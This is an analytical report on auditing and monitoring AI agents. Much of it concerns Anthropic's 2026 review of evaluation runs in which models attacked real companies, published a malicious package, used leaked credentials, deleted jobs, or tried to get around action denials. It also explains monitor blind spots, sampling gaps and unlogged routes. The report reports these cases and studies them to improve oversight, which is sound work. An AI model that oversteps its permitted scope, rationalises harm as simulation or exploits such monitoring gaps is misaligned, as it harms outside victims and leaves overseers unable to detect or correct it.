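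In another example, the model faced a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly. It considered a trick that would make the tests pass and remarked that this was arguably cheating. A record of calls would contain the altered code, so a capable monitor might find the trick, but only by working out what the code did and that the task did not allow it.

A stronger monitor only partly makes up for not having the agent's reasoning. When OpenAI let a weak monitor think for longer about a stronger agent, the monitor's scores improved, and they improved faster if it could read the agent's reasoning. An operator that stores only tool calls therefore benefits less from a more thorough monitor. Agents that wrote longer reasoning were generally easier to monitor, so an agent run on a low-effort setting to save money may leave less useful evidence.

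OpenAI chose its scoring formula so that the result does not depend on how common the behaviour is, which means the scores in these tests do not predict how many flags will be right. A monitor with true positive and true negative rates of 99% scores 0.98, close to perfect. On the earlier million runs, it would catch nearly all ten bad ones but also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

For open sabotage, the loss may be much smaller. Anthropic tested its monitor on agents that attempted a harmful side task while doing their assigned work. The monitor caught 94% of the attempts when the agent wrote no extended reasoning and 97% when it did. The comparison isn't exact, because agents that reason first may attempt different things, and the monitor was given the prompts in both cases.

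A log of calls alone is therefore reasonable for finding agents that deleted a database or contacted a forbidden server, but it is poorly suited to finding agents that failed on purpose. If the operator also keeps transcripts, rules can search the calls with little compute, and the monitor can read the reasoning behind the few that match. The monitor would also need to read some transcripts that no rule selected, because the rules would miss an agent whose calls all look ordinary.

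Saved transcripts may also allow staff to question the agent later. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its answers, substantially improved detection in many of the tests. The result is preliminary, and a later session can only reconstruct the model's reasons from the transcript.

Recorded reasoning can also be misleading. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a compromised agent tried to trick another agent into destroying a data store by describing the job as routine maintenance. Such an agent could also write reasoning that matches its story. The monitor still flagged all ten attacks at the destructive command.

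## What Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts found and missed in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored its employees' coding agents more closely than the models it was testing. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but later acknowledged that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then decided to search its old test runs for similar incidents.

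### The July search

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July. Staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day they had identified three incidents. They notified the affected organisations on 27 July, though they could not reach one, and published an account on 30 July. They reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of those runs made up the three incidents.

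All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The table also includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, from another of Irregular's exercises.

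| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's; in one run, downloaded user records and deleted an account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
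| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by mistake, failed to quit the task, then took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its token budget |

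Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package at about action 1,400, so a reviewer following the run would have had more than a thousand actions to stop it.

### The transcripts it missed

Because of how Anthropic chose what to examine, the July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on "an agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Presumably an AI agent decided where to look, instead of a program working through a complete list. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. They scanned them and found the fourth incident, which had taken place in January.

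If the set was never among the 141,006 runs, as Anthropic's description suggests, a better monitor would not have helped. The remedy is to have the system that launches test runs list every run in the period, and have staff check that each one is in the collection they search. Preparing the material for METR seems to have served as that check by accident.

Anthropic's July account gave the number of runs but not the first and last dates of the search, so outsiders could not tell whether January was included and had little chance of noticing the gap.

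### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and others from training environments, agents started by other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

The search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of those scanned. Claude then reviewed the selected transcripts. Anthropic found the four known incidents again and no others of "similar or worse severity".

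The search found the four known incidents again, which shows that their transcripts were in the collection, the first scan selected them and Claude recognised what had happened. This is much weaker evidence about the search's recall. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, finding all of them would rule out only a recall below about 47%, at 95% confidence.

The four known cases were not a random sample. All of them happened in one partner's exercises, and staff knew about them when designing the wider search. An earlier search had found all four, so they were probably among the easier cases to recognise. The kind of incident that Claude tends to misread would be missing from both the list of known cases and the new results.

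The result is more informative about how many similar incidents remain. If the collection had contained ten more, and the search had an independent 50% chance of finding each, it would have missed all ten only about one time in a thousand. Anthropic therefore has good grounds to believe that its transcripts do not contain many more long, open intrusions like these.

Anthropic has weaker grounds for ruling out other kinds of harm. Claude did not read the 472 million transcripts in which the first scan found no sign of internet access. An agent that damaged one of Anthropic's internal systems could easily leave no public address in its transcript. The scan also could not find an address inside a script if the transcript showed only the script's name.

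The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases. Anthropic discovered the false police tip almost three weeks after it published these results. Either that transcript was outside the collection, or the search missed it or ranked it too low for anyone to act on.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three then known, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

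By September, Anthropic regretted making "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, while a reckless model is willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

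Because the transcripts were stored, researchers could later show each tool result from the Mythos 5 run, without the rest of the run, to a separate copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly stated this about only 1% of them.

Some of that difference may have been reasonable, because Anthropic had told the model in the run that it had no internet access, while the copies saw each result without that context. The model had less excuse in the next experiment, in which researchers restarted the run just before it committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of restarts with this evidence, up from about 11% without it, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.

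When researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do so. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when researchers described its answer as a private note.

The other two models did not fit the July explanation well either. When asked, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to enter the system. When researchers asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. The internal research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

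Anthropic is unsure how much that last figure matters. If a run had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, half of such runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if the model's decisions were strongly linked, many runs might never stop.

Researchers also examined the models' internal activity, which weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it meant. Stronger support for the revised explanation comes from the experiments that changed what the model saw and measured what it did next. These experiments are still limited because a model simulated some of the tool results, other models graded most of the answers, and each restart began partway through a run in which the model was already misbehaving.

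### Replaying the incidents through the monitors

Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards, which it had not been using on these runs, would have caught the first three incidents. The table covers three of these safeguards: the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its released models; Claude Code's auto mode, which checks proposed actions before they run; and the offline monitor that Anthropic runs on internal use.

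| Check | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% | Would have denied 55% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

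The classifiers' perfect score is less impressive than it looks because they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably in response to instructions that described a hacking exercise. They also flagged many actions that came before the models reached the internet. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they would stop legitimate exercises too.

Auto mode's instructions allow the intended activities of capture-the-flag exercises. This was a problem with the internal research model because the attack looked unusually like one of these exercises. In the Mythos 5 run, auto mode would have denied most actions, but in a small number of restarts the model often tried to get around the denials with simple variations. Anthropic thinks auto mode would still have been broadly successful in that run.

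The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. In its reasoning, the model described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this, much as Anthropic's staff had in July. A flag rate of 1% would also have looked ordinary, because in April Anthropic's monitors had flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they read. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

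Removing the reasoning everywhere would not solve the problem, because the monitor caught the internal research model only through reasoning that described the harm. It flagged none of the tool calls or results on their own. An operator could have one monitor read the reasoning and another read only the calls and results, then investigate whatever either one flagged. That would have worked on these three incidents, but it would cost more to run and produce more false alarms, and three cases are too few to tell whether the extra alarms would be manageable. Anthropic has instead added a classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and it plans to make the main monitor harder to persuade.

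Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors for escape attempts catch these behaviours "reliably", but it gives no rates. It built the monitors after the July incidents, so success on those incidents is weak evidence of how well they would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Representative Casar's letters

Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask for the logs and for answers to 17 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had learned of the incidents only because it reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure, whether anyone had monitored the runs, and why Irregular had noticed nothing. They also asked on what basis Anthropic could say that no comparable incident remained undiscovered.

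Before the September retraction, the members of Congress had already pointed out that Anthropic's first explanation appeared to rest on the models' stated reasoning, although Anthropic's earlier research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the explanation in any other way, for example by rerunning the incidents with changes.

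Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, and the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw no indication in the reply that "Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents".

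According to Casar, the company had argued that the safeguards in its released products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". He objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test that claim without the logs. The later replay partly supports Anthropic, since the cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three runs. But the replay concerns prevention in other settings and doesn't address Casar's complaint that nobody noticed what had happened in the setting where the incidents occurred.

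On that point the evidence supports Casar. Anthropic had described its search as "proactive", and the search did find the intrusions before the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had detected them. But once staff looked, they identified all three in a day. The evidence had been in storage for up to three months, and no routine check had flagged it. The January incident, which Casar did not know about, went unnoticed for about seven months.

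Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully said which dates, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. A week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. It did not say exactly when it had found this incident, so it is unclear whether the company knew about it when it replied to him on 24 August. The September account provided some of what he had asked for, including the results of the experiments and a public transcript of the Mythos 5 run.

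The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) argues that regulatory duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, so a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report. It adds that few other developers could afford a search on this scale.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also paused riskier training environments for several weeks and moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. The response also included the blocking classifier and the wider offline monitoring described earlier.

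Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run tests without internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It asked them to have the model first try to escape under close supervision, so that people can find weaknesses before the real runs. It also asked for a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, and ends the run if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

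Testers should also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because models often look elsewhere when a target is offline, as the internal research model and Opus 4.6 did. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false.

Such instructions may become less effective during a long run. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets just before it would have done harm, it stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. An instruction at the start might still work better than these figures suggest, because it could keep the model from beginning an attack.

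A reliable way to quit could also help. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped it. When researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

METR's investigation could provide an outside check on the searches and on Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. By 9 September the two organisations had signed an extendable eight-week agreement that gave METR access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

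METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. It has released two other studies of Anthropic since the agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on that report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Until METR reports on the incidents, the public evidence that there were only four of this severity comes from Anthropic's own search.

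## Actions that never reach the audit stream

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered the logs of sub-agents (agents started by another agent), but it could not cover sub-agents that had no logs. In August 2026 the company had disclosed that an unlogged sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs from a computing cluster and that nobody could establish why. Gaps like this arise in ordinary use, without anyone trying to hide anything.

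### Six ways an action goes unrecorded

The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Example | What the audit stream contains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrapped the tool | A developer gives an agent a new calendar tool and forgets the wrapper | The agent's other calls, but nothing about the calendar |
| Custom or local setup | A researcher runs an agent from a home-made script | Nothing from that agent |
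| Sub-agent outside the wrapped scaffold | An agent starts a second agent from the command line | One shell call, but nothing the second agent does |
| General tool | One shell call runs a script that sends 180 web requests | The command and whatever the script printed |
| Tool on another company's servers | A travel service books a flight, charges a card and emails the traveller | The request and the service's reply |
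| A setting that turns logging off | An engineer disables logging during a fault and forgets to restore it | Nothing after the change |

A shell command or a request to a travel service leaves at least one record that a reviewer can follow. A calendar tool that someone forgot to wrap is easier to overlook, because the rest of the agent's log looks normal. A home-made script leaves no trace. OpenAI attributes most of the small gap in its own monitoring to custom or local setups.

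The general tool also makes coverage harder to define. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, all through wrappers, and one of them runs the script that sends 180 web requests. Coverage is 100% if only tool calls count as actions, but 10% if each web request counts too, because the audit stream then recorded 20 of 200 actions. An operator that reports its coverage therefore has to state what it counted.

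Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from its offline monitoring but logs most of it, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary by thezvi that quotes the company's August report at length. Staff can review the logged activity later if they have a reason to, which they could not do with an unrecorded action.

### Why a network log misses a local tool server

A company's network log may not fill all of these gaps. An agent has to use the network to reach outside systems, but many tools run on its own machine. When a developer adds a local MCP server to a coding agent, the scaffold usually starts the server as an ordinary program and connects to it through standard input and standard output, which are channels the operating system provides for passing text between programs.

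To read a file, the scaffold writes a line of text to one channel, naming the tool and the file. The server reads the line, opens the file and writes its contents to the other channel. As Kovrr points out, nothing crosses the network, so the company's network monitoring equipment misses the exchange wherever it is placed.

Some local servers use the network. If a local database tool passes a deletion command to a remote database, the network log will record the connection. If the connection is encrypted, the log won't show the command, and it may not show whether the agent or the developer's own software sent it.

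Security software on the machine may record that the scaffold started a tool server. Kovrr notes that this record doesn't show which function the agent called or what the server returned, and a server that stays open all day can handle hundreds of calls after a single start. Kovrr sells monitoring software, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but its explanation follows from how the scaffold and the server communicate. To record these calls in full, the operator needs a wrapper or a hook on the machine itself.

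### The sub-agent that deleted the jobs

The deletion appears in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July. According to the security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. These sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted the jobs.

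Staff discovered the deletions because of the damage. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

An audit record would have helped answer part of the question. If the command selected every job whose name began with "test", a careless choice of pattern would be the likely explanation. If it listed another team's jobs one by one, a slip would be harder to believe. Staff would also have needed the transcript to learn whether the sub-agent knew whose jobs they were. The cluster's own software might have kept a list of deleted jobs and the account that deleted them, but that list would not include the sub-agent's instructions or reasoning.

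Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Its April report described two other mass deletions, both by Claude Mythos Preview, as inadvertent, and the company had records of those because its monitor had flagged them. This makes a mistake more likely here too, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns a different agent on a different task.

How the deletion was discovered is more worrying than the deletion itself. People soon notice when their jobs disappear, but if the sub-agent had read a confidential file instead, nothing would have stopped working, and Anthropic might never have learned that unlogged agents were running on the cluster. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often unlogged agents do something wrong.

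Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it says would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks. These controls make a repeat less likely but do not create a log. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive clusters. The extension it announced on 31 August left out some agents, which it did not identify. It also said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

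### Eleven months without flags

The same report describes a gap that lasted much longer but left more evidence. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking requests for help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access during that period and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

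The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone who looked for flags from these platforms would have found none, the same result as if 50,000 people had never asked a dangerous question. If the record of each exchange had included a policy decision, even one that read "not checked", a single search would have returned millions of results.

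The missing records were of checks on conversations, but a tool wrapper can lose records of tool calls in the same way. If one setting controls both blocking and recording, an engineer who turns off blocking to fix a false alarm will also stop the log. Separate settings prevent this.

Anthropic had kept transcripts of the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately make harmful requests to test a model. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

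Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The search could recover what people had asked, and Anthropic could judge it afresh with a newer model. It could not restore the chance to block an answer or to question a contractor who had since left. It also had some blind spots of its own:

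- Sonnet 5 searched the human messages, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that received a dangerous answer.
- It flagged transcripts, not people. The average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges, and someone who spread a project over many short conversations might not have stood out in any of them. Anthropic makes the same point when it defends keeping customers' data for 30 days.
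- Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random 30 would have included none of them about one time in 20.

The small size of the red-teaming sample matters because harmful requests look normal in red-teaming. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have gotten a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The evidence on the other 62 transcripts is stronger because staff read all of them.

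Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, since nothing about the fault was specific to biology or contractors.

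### Estimating the gap from a second log

An operator can estimate how much its wrappers miss by comparing their records with a log that does not depend on them. Suppose that in one week the wrapper log holds 9,400 outbound requests, the network log holds 8,000, and 7,600 requests appear in both.

The wrapper therefore caught 7,600 of the 8,000 requests in the network log, or 95%. If it also caught 95% of all the requests that agents made, then its 9,400 records are 95% of the total:

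estimated total = 9,400 × 8,000 / 7,600 ≈ 9,900

Ecologists use the same method, known as capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Together, the two logs contain 9,400 + 8,000 − 7,600 = 9,800 different requests. The estimate before rounding is 9,895, so about 95 requests are in neither log. Staff cannot look these up to find out which agents made them or what they did.

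The 95% figure for the network log's requests is a simple count, and it is right if the matching is right. The estimated total also assumes independence, meaning that the wrapper is just as likely to record a request that the network log missed as one that the log contains. Chance alone would rarely move the estimate by more than about 25 requests if independence holds, but the error can be far larger if it doesn't.

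The estimate fails most easily when both logs miss the same activity. Suppose researchers working from home run agents in custom setups that make another 1,000 requests. These agents have no wrapper, and their traffic does not cross the company's network. All three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still about 9,900, but the true total is about 10,900 and the wrapper's coverage is 86%. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because neither log contains anything about those agents.

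A milder version of the problem appears in the data. Laptops that often leave the office may also be the machines where wrappers fail most often. The next table splits the same 9,400 and 8,000 requests between two kinds of machine.

| Machines | Wrapper log | Network log | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 7,000 | 7,200 | 6,950 | about 7,250 |
| Laptops | 2,400 | 800 | 650 | about 2,950 |
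| All, calculated together | 9,400 | 8,000 | 7,600 | about 9,900 |

Calculating the two groups separately gives a total of about 10,200 requests and lowers the wrapper's overall coverage figure from 95% to 92%. Staff can also see that they should look at the laptops, where the wrapper caught only 81% of the requests in the network log. Dividing the data by team, scaffold or time of day can reveal other weak spots, as long as each group has enough matches for a stable estimate.

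The estimated total will instead be too high if a company installs network recorders mainly where it has no wrappers, because the logs will overlap very little.

Matching the two logs can also introduce errors. Kovrr stresses that logs can be joined only if they share an identifier, which somebody has to arrange in advance. Without one, staff have to match requests by time and destination, which goes wrong when clocks are out of sync or an agent contacts the same server many times a minute. If staff missed one in 20 of the 7,600 true matches, they would count 7,220, estimate a total of about 10,400 and put the wrapper's coverage at 90%. Both logs must also count the same thing. If the wrapper records one shell command and the network log records the 180 requests it caused, staff have to decide which to count before they can compare the logs.

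A network log cannot help staff find missing actions that stay on one machine. Kovrr suggests two other independent sources for comparison. One is the log of the system on which the agent acts, such as a bank's list of payments. If that list is complete, staff do not need the independence assumption. For example, if the bank lists 200 payments by agents and the wrapper log contains 188 of them, the wrapper log covers 94% of payments, and staff can investigate the other 12 individually.

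The other source is the log kept by the company that hosts the model. An agent has to query its model before each tool call, so this log should contain the model's requests to use a tool even if nobody wrapped that tool. Comparing it with the wrapper log could expose tools that someone forgot to wrap, home-made scaffolds and unlogged sub-agents. The provider's log would not show what a program did after the agent started it. It also covers only models that this provider hosts, and the provider decides how long to keep the log.

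Whichever log the operator chooses, it should share no settings with the wrapper. Anthropic's internal-use flag shows how a single change can remove both a safeguard and the evidence that it is missing. If one flag could stop both the wrapper's log and the chosen log, their agreement during normal operation would falsely reassure the operator.

### Making gaps harder to overlook

The most direct remedy is to give the agent no way to act except through the wrapper. For a database, the wrapper can hold the password and add it to each request after saving the "attempted" entry. If a developer forgets the wrapper when connecting a new tool, the database rejects the tool's request because it lacks the password. The developer sees the error and fixes the connection. If the tool had its own password, it would have worked without leaving a record.

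Anthropic advises outside evaluators to keep the keys to the model outside the test environment and to block every outside connection from that environment except the one to the model. Anthropic also blocks all outbound traffic from its own computing clusters by default, so a new tool cannot reach an outside server until someone allows it.

This remedy doesn't cover actions that need no credential, such as reading an ordinary file or running a calculation. It also weakens over time if people work around it, for example by copying the database password into a settings file during an outage and leaving it there. When the wrapper holds the only password, the system fails closed, so a broken wrapper stops all work on that database.

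Narrow permissions help even where recording fails. If the sub-agent on Anthropic's cluster had held a credential that covered only its own jobs, it could not have deleted anyone else's. Kovrr recommends removing write access and irreversible actions from tools that nobody can observe. Many agents need such access to be useful, though, so operators can follow this advice for only some of the agents' work.

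An inventory lists every agent that should be running, with its owner, its machine and the audit stream it should feed. Staff can compare the list with the streams and investigate any agent that has none. The list has to come from a source other than the wrappers, such as the provider's bills, the credentials the company has issued or the programs running on each machine. A list compiled from people's memories will probably be incomplete, as Elastic found when hooks revealed far more tool servers than its staff had mentioned.

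Sub-agents are hard to list because they may exist only briefly. An hourly scan of the machines has a one in six chance of finding a sub-agent that runs for ten minutes. Requiring registration avoids this problem, because every agent has to query a model, and the service that runs the model can refuse any agent that has not registered and connected its log. Anthropic's planned controls against weaker safeguards will also act when an agent queries a model. But a company can enforce such a rule only on models it hosts or reaches through its own gateway, and an employee may run an open model on a laptop without using the company's servers or gateway.

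Anthropic's longer-term aim is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. As thezvi quotes the plan, the company would collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place and have AI analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour. It plans to do this by the time its models can automate much of its research. In thezvi's judgement, Anthropic is not close to completing this and the other measures planned for that point.

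Operators can also set an alert for when a stream falls silent. The right delay depends on how busy the stream is. If records arrive at random and average 12 an hour, the probability of an hour without any is about six in a million, so an alert after one hour would rarely be false. If they average one an hour, 37% of hours will be empty, and staff would have to wait 12 hours for a silence that is equally unlikely. In practice, agents work in bursts and may stop at weekends, so the regular reports of sequence numbers described earlier are a more reliable signal.

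Checking for missing signals detects a wrapper that has stopped, but not a tool accidentally left unwrapped on a machine where the wrapper still works, or an agent that never had a wrapper.

Staff can apply the same test to flags. The 1,197 transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged average three or four a day over the eleven months. The original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, and use of the platforms probably varied. But weeks without a flag should have looked strange, because red-teamers were deliberately writing harmful requests on those platforms. An alert would have worked only if someone had expected flags from the platforms, and Anthropic had not yet identified the platforms as a risk.

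Planted tests check logging more directly than alerts that wait for a silence. Once a week, staff could send a harmless marked request through each platform and have each agent's tools perform a marked action, then check that all of them reach the log. Testing the feedback platforms this way would have exposed the missing flags within about a week of May 2025. Like the alerts, these tests can check only the routes that staff know about, so they depend on a complete inventory.

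## How much is read and how much is caught

A record that reaches the audit stream may still go unread, because few operators can afford to have a model read everything. At Anthropic, the share a monitor reads depends on where the agent runs and what it does. The table shows the rates from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as a security blogger reports them in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The rates differ between Anthropic's two offline monitors, one of which sees only the agents' replies.

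| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Replies only | All |
| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Replies only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a significant effect, from common coding scaffolds | Replies and prompts | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Replies and prompts | 0.2% |
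| Everything else | Replies and prompts | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

It makes sense to read the most where agents can do the most damage, but a small change of setup can greatly change how much gets read. If a researcher moves a coding agent from a common scaffold to a home-made script, the chance that the prompt-reading monitor sees a given tool call could fall from 25% to 0.2%.

According to the blogger, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The main reason for the change was a UK AI Security Institute test in late July, in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions against real targets.

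Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents, but it gave no rates for the added traffic. From the announcement alone, the monitor could be reading a quarter of that traffic or one five-thousandth of it.

### The chance of reading at least one bad action

A monitor that samples at rate s skips any given action with probability 1 − s. If it picks each action independently, it skips all of an agent's k bad actions with probability (1 − s)^k. Therefore:

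chance of reading at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

| Sampling rate | 1 bad action | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Even a low sampling rate will eventually expose an agent that gets around its restrictions every day. A monitor that samples 0.2% of actions will probably have read at least one bad action by the time the agent has taken 1,000. The probability reaches 95% at about 1,500.

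A single harmful action is hard to catch because the formula then reduces to s, the sampling rate. An agent needs only one call to publish a password or delete a customer's account, and at 25% sampling the monitor skips three such calls in four. Waiting for more evidence doesn't help, since there may never be any, but the operator can raise the sampling rate for calls of that kind or check them before they run.

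As part of its case for low risk, Anthropic argues in its August report that people would probably limit the harm from most reversible threats before it became catastrophic. It reasons that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts, many of them would occur in monitored traffic, a monitor would probably detect at least one, and staff would then contain the damage. Anthropic rightly treats irreversible threats separately, because one success may be enough.

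The formula supports the claim that many monitored attempts will produce at least one detection. thezvi doubts the argument for another reason, which is that it requires the dangerous behaviour to look different from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If agents often get round restrictions to finish their work, a monitor may correctly flag an attempt at sabotage and a reviewer may still mistake it for that routine misbehaviour, which more sampling would not prevent.

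### Sampling calls or whole runs

The formula also depends on what the monitor samples. Suppose an agent makes 100 bad calls in one run. A monitor that samples individual calls at 0.2% has an 18% chance of reading at least one of them. If it samples whole runs at 0.2%, its chance is 0.2%, because it reads either all 100 calls or none. In both cases, it reads an average of 0.2 bad calls.

Sampling individual calls works better than sampling whole runs when any one of the calls is plainly wrong by itself, such as an attack on an outside server. It works badly when the monitor has to see several calls to recognise what the agent is doing. If the monitor needs at least three of the 100 calls, the chance that sampling calls will include enough of them is only about 0.1%, half the chance with sampled runs. If it needs five, the chance drops to about two in a million. A whole run also includes the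 user's instructions.

In its test, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and the blogger reports that ten of those runs led to actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. If each of the 17 counted as one item, a monitor sampling 0.2% of actions would have had a 3.3% chance of reading at least one of them. A monitor sampling 0.2% of runs would have had at most a 2% chance of reading a run that contained one. Each action may have involved several tool calls, which would raise the first figure but not the second.

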